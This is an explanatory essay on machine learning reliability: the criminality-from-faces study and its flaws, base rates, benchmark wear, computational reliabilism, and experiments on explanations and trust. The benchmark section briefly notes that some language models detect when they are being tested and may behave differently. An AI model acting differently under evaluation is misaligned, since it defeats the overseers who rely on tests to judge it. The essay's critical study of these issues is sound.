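On Wu and Zhang's photos, an accuracy of 89.51% means about 195 mistakes, whereas 95.4% would have meant about 85. A program that labelled every man a non-criminal would have been right 61% of the time.

### The random-label check

Wu and Zhang expected people to suspect overfitting, in which a program learns accidental details of its training cases that don't recur in new ones. So they repeated the experiment with random labels on the photos. Accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as guessing. They concluded that overfitting could not explain their result, since an overfitted program would have separated the randomly labelled photos too.

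This check is much weaker than it looks. If the labels are random, nothing in a photo predicts its label, so any program will get about half of the unseen photos right, even one that has memorised all its training photos. The original practice of testing on photos left out of training was a better protection against overfitting. Random labels also break the connection between a photo's label and its source, so a network that had merely learned to recognise photos supplied by the police would also have fallen to about 50%.

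They tested more directly whether the network was recognising cameras by adding random noise to the photos to mask any trace of the camera. Accuracy fell to 82.65%, and to 76.88% with more noise. Both figures are still well above 61%, so camera traces probably do not explain the whole result, though the noise would not remove any difference in how the men posed.

### Smiles, collars and sources

A separate program had picked out the parts of the face that best distinguished the criminals from the non-criminals. The criminals had a more curved upper lip, eyes slightly closer together, and a smaller angle between lines drawn from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth. On a scale from 0 to 1, this angle averaged 0.30 for the criminals and 0.39 for the non-criminals.

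Calling Bullshit's *Criminal machine learning*, a case study from a course on misleading uses of data, offers a simple explanation for the lip and the angle. When people smile, the corners of the mouth spread and the upper lip straightens. The sample photos and the composite faces in the paper seem to show non-criminals smiling faintly and criminals frowning. This would be unsurprising if companies chose flattering pictures of their staff for their websites, while the police used ordinary ID photos.

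Wu and Zhang answered that they had controlled for obvious expressions such as smiles, though not for fainter ones. Their Chinese students and colleagues thought the composite faces of non-criminals looked more relaxed, but did not see them as smiling. This reply does not help Wu and Zhang much, because looking relaxed in a photograph is not a sign of honesty either.

The researchers have a better reply to another objection. Scientific American's *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images?* notes that the criminals in the sample photos wore T-shirts and the non-criminals wore suits, which a powerful algorithm would easily pick up. The researchers had cropped out the clothes before training, though they admitted they could not control for the men's social and economic status and expected their programs to do worse if they could.

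The labels were also doubtful because they recorded convictions, so the network may have learned which faces judges tend to convict. Calling Bullshit cites research in which juries were more likely to find unattractive defendants guilty. Wu and Zhang later called it "a serious oversight" to have treated convictions as the truth about who is a criminal.

Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, identify a more general fault. The two groups of photos came from entirely different sources, so any consistent difference between the sources would help the network tell the groups apart. They found the same fault in a later study that reported 97% accuracy. Its photos of "criminals" were printed mugshots digitised with one model of camera, while its "non-criminals" were photographed directly with various cameras. One of that study's authors told them that the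 journal would retract it.

To show how easily such scores arise, Bowyer and colleagues took 1,721 mugshots and 1,721 pictures from a public collection of faces. They trained a simple program on 60% of them, and it sorted the rest with 95.86% accuracy. When they tried it on 689 photos from a third collection, where they expected almost nobody to have a conviction, it labelled 63% of the people criminals. The experiment shows that a program can score above 95% on this task without having learned anything about crime. It doesn't show what Wu and Zhang's network had learned, because the photos used to train that network were more alike to begin with.

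### Could looking inside have helped?

Durán uses this case to argue against transparency as well as accuracy, and bases the circularity objection on it. In *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, which gives an earlier version of the argument, Durán says that transparency of this kind tells us about an algorithm's performance, not about the scientific value of its outputs.

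A description of the network could have shown why the score was worthless, though Durán is right that it could not have shown that a man was a criminal. If a saliency map had kept marking the corners of the mouth, a researcher might have thought of smiles, photographed the same men smiling and serious, and checked whether the labels changed. Bowyer and colleagues suspect that if such an algorithm could explain its conclusions, the explanations would be nonsensical, and that this would ideally alert its makers.

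However, seeing which features a model uses does not always reveal its faults. Wu and Zhang published the lip and angle measurements and interpreted them as signs of criminality, while their critics thought they reflected a smile. Other faults, such as reliance on traces left by a camera, would not show up as a recognisable feature because those traces are spread over the whole picture.

As Calling Bullshit stresses, its criticism did not require looking inside the algorithms either, because the way the researchers had gathered the photos was reason enough for doubt. The explanation about smiles did start from a list of the features that separated the groups, but that list came from a program that analysed the photos, not from an inspection of the network, so it does not clearly support either side.

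Durán also says that Wu and Zhang would have no justification for calling anyone a criminal from facial traits alone, however accurately their algorithm classified photos. This is hard to reconcile with Durán's own view that a reliable algorithm justifies belief in its outputs. Bowyer and colleagues suggest a fairer test, using pairs of identical twins in which only one twin has a criminal record. If a program picked the right twin in 95 of 100 new pairs, all photographed the same way, a reliabilist would have to take its next answer seriously.

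Bowyer and colleagues do not expect any program to pass. They imagine photographs of one man before he thinks of a crime, after he decides on it, after he commits it, in prison and after his release. Nothing in this history would change his face in a distinctive way, and they see no sensible way to decide which photos a program should label "criminal". Their argument gives us a strong reason to look for a fault in the test when a program scores 90%. That reason comes from outside the algorithm, from what people know about crime and faces.

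### How often is a positive result right?

Even an honest score can mislead the doctor if melanoma is rare among the moles she photographs. Sensitivity is the share of malignant moles that the classifier labels malignant, and specificity is the share of harmless moles that it labels benign. Suppose both are 95%, and that 1% of moles are malignant. Among 10,000 moles, we would expect the following:

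| | Labelled malignant | Labelled benign |
|---|---|---|
| 100 malignant moles | 95 | 5 |
| 9,900 harmless moles | 495 | 9,405 |

The classifier labels 590 moles malignant and is right about 95 of them, or 16%. In general, if s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and p the share of moles that are malignant, then

share of positive labels that are right = s·p / [s·p + (1 − c)(1 − p)]

In the example with the ruler, where one mole in five was malignant, about 83% of the moles that the same classifier labelled malignant were cancerous. Its accuracy is 95% in both clinics. In this clinic, a benign label is far more trustworthy than a malignant one, because only 5 of the 9,410 moles labelled benign are cancerous. A mole labelled malignant has a 16% risk of being cancer, so the doctor would be wrong to believe that it probably is, but that risk is a very good reason to order a biopsy.

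A useless program can even be more accurate than the classifier. One that labels every mole benign would be 99% accurate in this clinic, but it would miss every melanoma.

Wu and Zhang used the same reasoning to reassure their critics. They put the crime rate in China at 0.36%, their network's sensitivity at 89% and its false alarm rate at 7%, and calculated that a man it labelled criminal would have only a 4.39% chance of breaking the law. They seem to have used the network's accuracy as its sensitivity, since a sensitivity of 89% and a false alarm rate of 7% would have given an accuracy of 91.4% on their photos. Correcting this would barely change the result. Criminals made up 39% of the men in their photos, about a hundred times the rate they assumed for the country, so the test produced far fewer false alarms for each criminal identified than ordinary use would.

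### What a test score guarantees

Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, set out when a test score does support a conclusion about new cases. Statisticians imagine that each case, a photograph X with its true label Y, comes at random from a fixed source, the distribution P. The accuracy of a classifier f is the probability that f(X) = Y for a new case from P. If engineers test f on N such cases, the share it gets right is an estimate of that accuracy. One standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits how far off the estimate is likely to be:

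probability that the estimate is off by δ or more ≤ 2·exp(−2Nδ²)

With 1,000 photographs, the chance that the measured accuracy is off by five percentage points or more is at most 1.3%. The formula gives no useful limit on that chance for the mole classifier, which got 95 right out of only 100 photographs. A more exact method puts the classifier's accuracy between about 89% and 98%.

The guarantee assumes that nobody used the test cases to choose the classifier. Suppose engineers write 1,000 programs that label moles by tossing a coin, and test them all on the same 100 photographs. The best program will probably get about 66 right, but it will get only about half right on new photographs. Engineers do something similar when they adjust a network, look at its test score and adjust it again. Grote and colleagues therefore say that engineers can use a test set only once. Durán similarly complains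 that people can manufacture a high score by their choice of data and settings.

The other assumption is that new cases come from the same distribution as the test cases. Often they do not, which is called distribution shift. Grote and colleagues give the example of COVID-19, which mutated until many of its early symptoms no longer helped predict who had it. Acting on a model's prediction can also change the outcome. If a government imposes a lockdown because a model predicts a wave of infections, the wave may never come. People can also deliberately alter an image, in ways too small for a human to see, so that a network gets it badly wrong.

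Shortcut learning is a different problem, because the fault is there from the start and a shift only exposes it. A network takes a shortcut when it relies on something that accompanies the right answer in its data but not elsewhere, such as a ruler next to a mole or notes in the margin of a scan. As long as the test photographs contain the same rulers, the shortcut raises the score. Grote and colleagues add that outside textbook cases it can be hard to tell whether a pattern is a shortcut, since people often do not know enough about the causes involved. In practice, engineers combine subject knowledge, tests on data from elsewhere, explanation methods and repeated retraining.

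Opacity matters somewhat even to someone who cares only about correct outputs. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical AI is a problem to the extent that it may stop people from ensuring a model works on new patients, or from combining its output well with a doctor's judgement.

Average accuracy can also hide a shift that affects only some patients. Suppose the test set contained 950 photographs of moles on pale skin, of which the classifier got 920 right, and 50 on dark skin, of which it got 30 right. Its overall accuracy is 95%, but for a patient with dark skin the relevant figure is 60%. Grote and colleagues report Stefan Buijsman's proposal that a belief comes from a reliable process if the process is reliable in circumstances similar to the actual ones. This makes the doctor's task easier in one way, because the classifier need not work everywhere. But someone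 has to decide which patients count as similar, and the more narrowly they define the group, the fewer test cases it will contain.

### Benchmarks that wear out

Developers of language models compare their systems on public tests called benchmarks, and use the same ones for months or years. In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, on which models try to fix real software bugs, had lost its value. The research group Epoch AI explained in *SWE-bench Verified* that September that models had seen some of the problems during training, and that many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The first fault raises scores and the second lowers them, so a buyer cannot correct for them by taking a few points off. Some recent models can also often detect that they are being tested, so their behaviour in the test may be a poor guide to what they do in ordinary use.

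## Can reliability justify trust in a system nobody understands?

Test scores become outdated, and people can manufacture them, but a hospital can also judge the mole classifier's reliability by asking who built it, whether its categories match what dermatologists know about skin cancer, and how it performed when other clinics tried it. According to computational reliabilism, such evidence can show that a system is reliable, and its reliability can justify believing its outputs even if nobody understands how it produces them.

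### From simulations to medicine

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, worked out the view for computer simulations. A climate simulation takes far more steps than a person could check, which seems to threaten any claim to know something from its results. They compare this to an old worry about mathematics. Mathematicians say that every composite number is a product of primes, but nobody can check them all because there are infinitely many. Mathematicians instead rely on methods of proof that cover every case at once, but one can then ask why those methods deserve trust.

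Durán and Formanek answer with a version of Goldman's reliabilism, in which a person's belief is justified if they hold it because a reliable simulation produced it. They explain reliability with Goldman's espresso machine example. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's cup is more likely to be good than if an unreliable machine made today's by luck. This comparison is too weak to define reliability, because it sets no minimum. A machine that makes a good cup four times in ten will probably do better tomorrow than one that makes a good cup two times in ten and got lucky today, but nobody would call either reliable.

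Goldman's theory does not require anyone to have reasons for thinking a process reliable, so it does not explain why scientists put so much effort into checking their simulations. Durán and Formanek therefore amend it to require that a researcher who considers a checking procedure reliable give reasons for thinking so. Schmidt and Blatt read the amended theory as a hybrid, in which the system must be reliable and someone must be able to show that it is. This helps with the case of the doctor who believes the classifier's labels out of habit, but only if she is among the people who need reasons, and the 2018 theory leaves open whether she is.

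The amendment also has a drawback. A simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated may start from a random arrangement of households, so its results depend on a random number generator. That generator must be reliable too, and so must the methods for testing it. Durán and Formanek say they cannot answer where this chain ends. This is awkward for the theory, because its defenders later objected that transparency leads to a regress.

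Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence for reliability. The first is verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares the results with real-world measurements. The second is robustness analysis, which builds several models with different structures to see whether they all give the same result. If they do, the result is less likely to come from one model's simplifications. The third is the past successes and failures of the techniques involved, and the fourth is expert knowledge. Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge rather weak by itself because it can be idiosyncratic, and verification and validation stronger because they depend on mathematics.

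When Durán and Jongsma applied the theory to medical AI in 2021, they noted that some of these sources would need adjusting. Verification is the hardest to apply to machine learning. Scientists write the equations for a climate simulation before anyone programs it, so engineers can compare the program with the equations. Nobody has equations for identifying malignant moles. Engineers can verify that the training program does what they intended, but they have no such standard for the network it produces. Machine learning therefore has only part of the strongest support that the theory had in 2018.

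### A tendency to be right

In the published version of *Beyond transparency*, a 2026 book chapter, Durán changes one term in the earlier draft's definition of justified belief. The output must now come from a "reliable algorithmic system" instead of a "reliable algorithm". The system includes the people, data and practices around the program. It is reliable if its outputs are true most of the time, or scientifically valid, or accurate representations of the world. This requires people to have specified, coded, implemented and maintained the algorithm according to a range of reliability indicators.

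Reliability in this sense is a propensity. Durán follows the philosopher William Alston, who counts a method as reliable if it would usually give good results over an appropriate range of cases. A new classifier has no track record, but it may already have a strong tendency to label moles correctly, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. A program that tosses a coin has no such tendency, yet it has a 1 in 32 chance of getting its first five patients right. Nobody can observe a propensity directly, but a track record is evidence for it, and so are facts about how people built and tested the system.

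The definition is less clear about whether the indicators are only evidence of reliability or part of what makes a system reliable, and Durán declines to take a strong position. Suppose a careless team with poor data happens to produce a classifier that would label 95% of moles correctly at any clinic. If the indicators are only evidence, people are justified in believing its labels, although nobody has good grounds for calling it reliable. If the indicators are part of reliability, people are not justified, but then justification depends on something besides the tendency to be right. The first reading fits the idea of reliabilism better, but the second is closer to the definition's wording.

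### Three types of indicator

Durán sorts the indicators into three types and illustrates them with BenevolentAI, the system that proposed the arthritis drug baricitinib for COVID-19.

Technical performance includes how engineers collect data, choose a design, test the system and handle errors. BenevolentAI uses best-first search, which explores the most promising path through a network of facts before the others and has a good record in drug discovery. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software gave patients overdoses, is an example of poor technical performance. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, its operators lacked the training to respond to them, and it had no backup safety mechanism. A hospital could have treated any of these facts as a warning without knowing where the bugs were.

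Indicators of computer-based scientific practice concern whether a system uses the concepts and theories of the relevant science, and whether people with the right expertise helped to build it. Even a familiar concept such as health can cause problems, because a program applies its programmers' definition to everyone. It might count people as healthy if their measurements are normal, but some communities regard anyone who has received a blood transfusion as unhealthy. BenevolentAI does well on this type of indicator. Its graph draws on research papers and data from the drug industry, and it incorporates biological models that relate genes to the effects of drugs.

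Durán contrasts BenevolentAI with an imaginary twin, BenevolentAI*, which proposes a drug from data analysis alone. Researchers would not be justified in believing the twin until they had related its proposal to what they knew about COVID-19 and run some clinical trials. Wu and Zhang's classifier of criminal faces is Durán's real-world example of "just a bunch of data analysis". But if the twin's proposals were right as often as BenevolentAI's, a reliabilist would have no reason to treat the two systems differently. To justify the distinction, Durán has to argue that a system built on established science is more likely to be right in untested cases. That is plausible for drugs, though only experience can show how much difference it makes.

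In the remaining type, the social construction of reliability, scientists and others debate a system's outputs, try to replicate them and decide whether to accept them. After BenevolentAI's proposal, the physician Ennio Favalli and colleagues warned that baricitinib would block interferon, a substance the body uses against viruses. This could make patients more vulnerable to infections such as shingles, with the greatest danger to those with weak immune systems. Peter Richardson's team, which had used BenevolentAI to find the drug, largely agreed. Research continued, and further laboratory tests supported the proposal. In Durán's view, the debate helped settle how much evidence the output needed and which errors people could tolerate.

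This is a convincing account of how scientists came to accept baricitinib, but we learn much less from it about BenevolentAI. One good proposal is weak evidence that the system generally makes good ones, and the later tests were of the drug, not the system. Once researchers have good evidence that a drug works, they can believe it wherever the idea came from, just as the doctor can believe a laboratory's report on a mole without considering the classifier. The social indicators would support the system itself if scientists had followed up many of its proposals and counted how many succeeded.

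Durán also uses the pneumonia study to show that the first two types of indicator are not enough. The model's asthma finding was statistically accurate, but doctors would have assumed it predicted risk under the same care for everyone. Their objections belong to the social type. Yet the researchers in the 1990s learned of the asthma pattern by reading a rule, so in this case at least, the community's debate depended on transparency.

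### Reliable where?

According to Durán, IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments accurately in the United States, but when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched the local doctors' best judgement. Durán concludes that a system can be reliable in one place and not in another, because the people who specify, code and maintain it build their own habits and assumptions into it.

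Journalists reported that many of the claims made for Watson were exaggerated, so its American success may have been smaller than it looked. Agreement with local doctors is also an imperfect measure, since the doctors may be wrong, or two treatments may be equally good. But a hospital in Copenhagen would still be unwise to rely on results from New York. A claim that a system is reliable should specify for which patients and in which hospital.

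Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, asks which inputs should count when we measure a system's reliability. If the range is broad, nearly every system is unreliable. Most possible images, for example, are meaningless static, which an image classifier will usually label as something anyway. Classifiers can also fail on realistic images. In a 2019 experiment, Michael Alcorn and colleagues showed image classifiers familiar vehicles in unusual positions. The classifiers labelled a scooter doing a wheelie as a parachute and an overturned school bus as a snowplough, and they got 97% of the possible poses wrong. They may still be very good at recognising vehicles that are upright on a road, which is how vehicles usually appear in the images they are given.

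One might therefore describe the process more narrowly, as "believing the classifier about upright vehicles". But Goldman left open how to choose among broader and narrower descriptions of a process, a question philosophers call the generality problem. Most of the proposals Buijsman considers classify processes by what goes on in the believer's mind. On these proposals, a user who simply believes whatever appears on the screen follows the same process every time, however strange the image.

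The philosopher James Beebe instead divides a process according to any factor that changes its success rate, but this leads to absurd results. Suppose someone multiplies numbers by adding them. This method almost always fails for positive whole numbers, but it works for 2 × 2, because 2 + 2 is also 4. If we narrow the process to "adding in order to multiply 2 by 2", it is 100% reliable. We could do the same for any lucky guess, so every true belief would come from a perfectly reliable process.

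Buijsman prefers to keep the broad description and limit the cases over which we measure success. The philosopher Peter Graham proposed limiting them to normal circumstances, but it is hard to say what these are for AI. The training data may leave out normal cases, such as most people's faces. The designers' intentions are no better a guide, because designers can hope for too much or, as with the language model GPT-3, be surprised by how much their system can do.

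Buijsman proposes measuring a system's reliability over cases that have similar inputs to the actual one and concern similar beliefs. If a system says that a picture shows a hammer, we should look at other pictures that it labels "hammer" and at pictures of hammers that it misses. The system's success over these cases must also not be an accident. One set of programs for telling men from women by their faces was about 99% accurate for white men, but one of the programs was only 65.3% accurate for the group it handled worst. On this proposal, the same program can justify a belief about one person's sex but not about another's.

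The clinic where 1% of 10,000 moles are malignant shows both a strength and a weakness of the proposal. The classifier there has a sensitivity and specificity of 95%. For the label "malignant", Buijsman's range contains the 590 moles that received the label and the 5 melanomas that the classifier missed. The classifier was right about 95 of these 595 moles, or 16%, so the proposal implies that the doctor should not believe the label, which seems correct. For the label "benign", the range contains the 9,410 moles that received it and the 495 harmless moles labelled malignant. The classifier was right about 9,405 of these 9,905 moles, or 95%, but more than 99.9% of its benign labels are correct. False alarms about other moles matter to someone choosing a classifier, but not to a doctor who already has a benign label and wants to know whether to believe it.

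Buijsman acknowledges two remaining gaps. Nobody has yet explained precisely when success is non-accidental, and the required range is specified only as reasonably large but not too large.

### Rare but egregious errors

Humphreys argued in 2020 that one appalling mistake can be enough to stop us from calling a system reliable, even if the mistake barely changes its success rate. For example, a face recognition program might always identify the right suspects until it places an innocent person at a murder scene.

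Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) treats this as a serious challenge and illustrates it with the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket. Part of the rocket's guidance software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked on every flight. But Ariane 5 flew differently, and its horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the space the program had reserved for it. The rocket destroyed itself after about 37 seconds, which was a single failure across all flights and tests.

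Durán's replies depend on what caused the error. Some errors are random, such as when a temporary fault corrupts one calculation. These are "epistemic bad luck", like a wrong guess by a student who generally understands the subject, and they don't show that the system is unreliable. Durán proposes running the system again under similar conditions to find out whether an error is random. If the same serious error recurs, it is probably systematic.

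This test sets aside very few of a trained network's errors. A mole classifier normally gives the same photograph the same label, so it will repeat almost all its mistakes. For systematic errors, Durán looks for the indicator that failed and suggests a different remedy for each kind of failure.

| What went wrong | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The indicator holds only under certain conditions | A face recognition system works well until people start wearing masks | Suspend trust until the conditions return or engineers adapt the system |
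| The indicator is the wrong one | Wu and Zhang relied on facial measurements to identify criminals | Replace it if a better indicator is available that would undermine the belief |
| An indicator is missing | NarxCare, which scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name | Let doctors and scientists debate and, if necessary, overrule the output |

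The first remedy is sensible, because a border guard can see that a traveller is wearing a mask and know that the system was not designed for masks. The others mostly help after someone has discovered the mistake, and with NarxCare, nobody had thought of pets. Durán suggests that doctors look more closely in critical cases, for instance by checking a patient's history whenever the system flags her. That would have protected this patient, but a doctor who checks the history before believing the warning no longer has epistemic trust in it. This remedy for the worst errors therefore requires doctors to stop trusting the outputs that could cause them.

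Treating reliability as a propensity gives reliabilists a better reply. One failure hardly changes a long track record, but it can reveal a lot about how a system would behave in other cases. The Ariane failure revealed that the software would fail whenever the velocity exceeded a certain limit, which was to be expected on the new rocket. NarxCare's mistake suggested that it could misjudge anyone whose pets took similar drugs. The errors were rare only because such cases had been rare. The system may be wrong in most cases of this kind, and Buijsman's range would pick out those cases.

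This accounts for errors that reveal a wider fault, but not for an error that is serious only because of its consequences. Suppose two classifiers each mislabel 5 moles in 1,000, but one misses melanomas and the other raises false alarms. They produce true beliefs at the same overall rate, although the first is far more dangerous to patients. Humphreys would count this difference against the first classifier's reliability. One can also say that it affects what the doctor should do with the classifier's labels. Durán replies more generally that errors are inevitable and no theory of justification can rule them out. He adds that baricitinib's danger to people with weak immune systems does not make BenevolentAI unreliable for everyone else.

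### Weighing the indicators

Suppose the hospital has to choose between two classifiers. One has excellent results from three outside clinics, but no dermatologist helped design it. Dermatologists designed the other, but only one clinic has tested it. Durán admits the theory does not yet say which indicators take precedence, how much each should count, or what to do when they conflict. The importance of the indicators varies with context, old ones can lose their value, and the list may be incomplete.

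We could weigh an indicator by how much more often reliable systems have it than unreliable ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all medical classifiers are reliable, and that outside clinics had tested 80% of those that later proved reliable and 20% of those that did not. Learning that outside clinics had tested a classifier would then raise the probability that it is reliable from 50% to 80%. If dermatologists had helped to design 90% of the reliable ones and 75% of the unreliable ones, learning that they had helped to design this one would raise the probability only to about 55%. Nobody seems to have the real numbers. To get them, someone would have to follow many systems and count their successes and failures, so the weights of the other indicators would also depend on track records.

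Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, raises three problems for the theory. The first, which is close to this one, is how warrant passes from a practice to a system and why an indicator should make a system more credible. Durán answers that there is nothing "spooky" about it. We trust a microscope because its makers applied the laws of optics, because its users know what they are looking at, and because other scientists can judge what they report. This fairly describes how people come to trust instruments, but the laws of optics also explain why a well-made lens gives a true image. No comparable theory explains why a network built by good dermatologists should be right about a particular mole, so only experience can connect their expertise to the classifier's accuracy.

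### Does transparency come back in?

Some of the indicators require somebody to look inside the system. Engineers have to read a program's code to check it for errors, and experts have to know what its categories are to judge whether they make medical sense. Durán is sympathetic to Emanuele Ratti and Mark Graves's proposal to count documentation of the developers' motives and code as an indicator of reliability, but adds that such documentation is often incomplete and leaves out much of what the experts know. Much of this is what Creel calls functional or structural transparency.

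Alvarado's other two challenges concern this dependence. One is that an artefact cannot be reliable independently of its internal features. In one sense this is obviously true, since a classifier identifies moles correctly because of how it works internally. But the same is true of a thermometer, so the challenge is a threat only if someone must know about the classifier's internal features to vouch for it.

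Schmidt and Blatt, drawing on Alvarado, argue that certifiers need a construction model. The last challenge, about opacity and errors, gives a reason to agree. Testers cannot try every photograph, but if they know the classifier learned from pictures with rulers in them, they will test it on pictures without rulers.

A computational reliabilist can accept all of this by counting knowledge of the design as one more indicator, as Durán and Jongsma did when they added transparency to their list. The theory is then no longer an alternative to every kind of transparency, but reliabilists can still say that neither the doctor nor anyone else needs to know how this photograph led to this label. Creel could accept much of that, since she never claimed that people need all three kinds of transparency in every case. Reliabilists mainly disagree with people who demand an explanation of each output before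 anyone may believe it.

### Who is relying on the system, and for what?

The radiation-mapping robot in Schmidt and Blatt's example can also recognise objects, and may display a result such as "door, 100%". A beginner will probably conclude that the robot is certainly facing a door, while someone who knows how such scores arise will be more careful. The same output can therefore lead to a reliable belief in one person and an unreliable one in another. Schmidt and Blatt object that computational reliabilism attributes reliability to the computer, even though the person is also part of the process that produces the belief.

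Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 moles and gets 900 right. A doctor who believes every label will be right 90% of the time. A more experienced doctor knows where the classifier tends to fail and withholds belief in 100 labels, 60 of them wrong and 40 right. Of the 900 labels she believes, 860 are right, or nearly 96%. If reliability required 95%, her beliefs would be justified and her colleague's would not, although both used the same classifier. Durán noted in 2025 that the process includes the setting in which people use an algorithm, but Schmidt and Blatt point out that he did not work out the consequences.

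Schmidt and Blatt also ask where the threshold for reliability should be. Being right more often than wrong is the least we could require, and in most uses we would want much more. They think the threshold rises with the stakes, and support this with a well-known pair of cases. A man plans to deposit a cheque on Saturday because he remembers that the bank is open then. If a delay would cost him only a small fine, we may be willing to say he knows the bank will be open. If a delay would be disastrous, we are more likely to say he doesn't know and should check, although his evidence is the same.

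Philosophers call this pragmatic encroachment, and many reject it. They would say that the man's belief is equally justified in both cases, but that he has more reason to check in the second. If Schmidt and Blatt are right, Humphreys has a point about terrible errors, since a system could be reliable enough for sorting holiday photographs but not for identifying murder suspects. On their opponents' view, the stakes affect only what people should do. Either way, an officer searching a suspected bomb laboratory needs better evidence before relying on the robot than someone trying it out in an empty office.

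Few users can gather this evidence themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want institutions to certify systems by testing them against recognised standards, while other experts and the public scrutinise the certifiers. A certificate should cover the people using the machine as well as the machine itself. For example, an officer has to learn that the robot's radiation map does not show where gamma rays overlap with alpha or beta rays. The doctor in the clinic could then have an accessible reason to believe the classifier, namely that a competent body has tested it with doctors like her on patients like hers. She would not need to understand the network, but the arrangement fails if the certifier is careless or she ignores the limits it sets.

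### Believing the output and acting on it

Durán and Jongsma concede that a doctor can be justified in believing an algorithm's output without being justified in acting on it. Their example is an algorithm that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection. If the predicted risk is high, some doctors will give antibiotics at once, citing safety. Others, also citing safety, will wait for the first symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill.

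More accuracy would not necessarily settle the matter. Suppose everyone knows that 20 of every 100 babies with such a warning will develop sepsis. Treating all 100 would expose 80 babies to side effects without benefit, while waiting would delay treatment for the other 20. Doctors who agree about these numbers can still disagree about which harm is worse.

Durán and Jongsma say that justified belief is necessary for action but not sufficient. A doctor deciding whether to give antibiotics to one of these babies needs a justified belief about the risk of sepsis. She may be right to treat the baby even though she does not believe it will develop sepsis, since the chance is only one in five.

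Andrew Smart and colleagues made a related argument in 2020, in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*. They thought most people already judge machine learning as reliabilists do, without using the word. But they argued that when a decision has serious moral consequences, reliability does not morally justify using the system, and people have to surround its outputs with sound human procedures.

The best treatment also depends on the patient's values. A system that ranks cancer treatments by survival time will put the wrong one first for someone who would rather have a shorter life with less suffering. Durán and Jongsma want such systems to offer several suitable treatments, with their risks and side effects, for doctor and patient to discuss. They attribute the problem to the lack of choice rather than to opacity, because a ranking that everyone understood could override the patient's wishes just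 as easily.

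## Do explanations help people trust AI when they should?

Even after a certifier has approved the mole classifier, the doctor will sometimes accept a wrong label or overrule a right one. Manufacturers offer explanations partly to prevent both mistakes. Whether explanations do so depends on how people use them, which researchers have studied in experiments.

People rely on a system appropriately when they accept its right outputs and reject its wrong ones. Accepting a wrong output is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. An explanation that leads a doctor to accept more of a classifier's labels, both right and wrong, raises her trust without making her reliance more appropriate.

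This is easy to miss in a study. In an invented example, the doctor accepts 80% of correct labels and 50% of wrong ones without explanations, and 90% and 60% with them. If the classifier is right half the time, she reaches the correct diagnosis in 65% of cases with or without explanations. But if it is right 95% of the time, explanations raise her score from 78.5% to 87.5%. She has only become more deferential, but the higher score makes her look like a better judge. She would have scored 95% by accepting every label.

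### Relying without monitoring

Ferrario and Loi, in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, treat trust as relying on something with little or no monitoring. Monitoring is whatever the doctor does to validate an output, such as discussing it with a colleague or checking the quality of the data. A doctor can monitor a lot or a little, and she may or may not have a justified belief that the system is trustworthy, which gives four types of doctor:

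| | Monitors little | Monitors a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Has a justified belief that the system is trustworthy** | Has used it many times, knows its error patterns and has discussed its logic with the engineers | Finds it useful but wants to catch its obvious mistakes |
| **Has no such belief** | Goes by colleagues' superficial praise or a pleasant interface | Started the job a few days ago and has never used it |

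On this account, an explanation contributes to trust if and only if it helps justify the belief that the system is trustworthy and that belief causes the doctor to monitor the system less. The second condition is not met if a doctor has read about a system's good test results but monitors it little only because the hospital gives her no choice.

Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations meet either condition when the doctor is deciding whether to trust the AI itself. Engineers have established methods for testing reliability without explanations. Studying an explanation is also a form of monitoring, so a doctor who examines every heatmap does not trust the classifier in Ferrario and Loi's sense. They accept that explanations can help engineers debug a model, but say that the improved model's test results then justify trusting it.

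The last point is hasty. The model with the asthma rule would have done well on the usual test, so a hospital had better reason to trust a model whose rules doctors had read and corrected than one with the same score whose rules nobody had read. But a heatmap for each new patient does not provide this kind of reason.

*Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* describes a similar conflict, using the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of trust as an unquestioning attitude. Decision-makers benefit from explanations only if they examine them critically, so asking a doctor both to trust a system and to scrutinise its explanations demands incompatible attitudes. One solution would be to give the two jobs to different people. Another might be for the doctor to check the explanations closely for her first few hundred patients and less closely after that.

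Ferrario and Loi's own solution is that the patient trusts the doctor and classifier together, which they call the "AI-user dyad", rather than the classifier alone. In their example, a dermatologist disagrees with a classifier that is more accurate on average than doctors with her experience, so she hesitates to overrule it. An explanation then shows that the classifier relied on pixels far from the lesion, and she follows her own judgement. The explanation has made her trust this output less, but it may give the patient more reason to trust the pair. If this happens often enough, doctors with explanations should be right more often than doctors without them, which an experiment can test.

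### Feeling trust and noticing mistakes

Early experiments often measured trust by asking people about it. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) describes an online course in which students graded each other's essays and an algorithm adjusted the grades for harsh, lenient or inaccurate graders. Kizilcec randomly assigned the 103 learners to see only their final grade, the grade with a short description of the adjustment, or both of these plus the original grades and how the algorithm had changed them. The learners then rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate they thought it was, and how far they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged their answers into a score from 0 to 6.

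| What learners saw | Average trust if the grade was lower than expected | Average trust if it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and description | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, description and original grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

A grade counted as lower than expected if it was more than two points below the learner's own grade for the essay. In the first and last rows, learners with lower grades than expected trusted the system about one standard deviation less than the others, but in the middle row the difference disappeared. Kizilcec concluded that designers should give people some information, but not too much.

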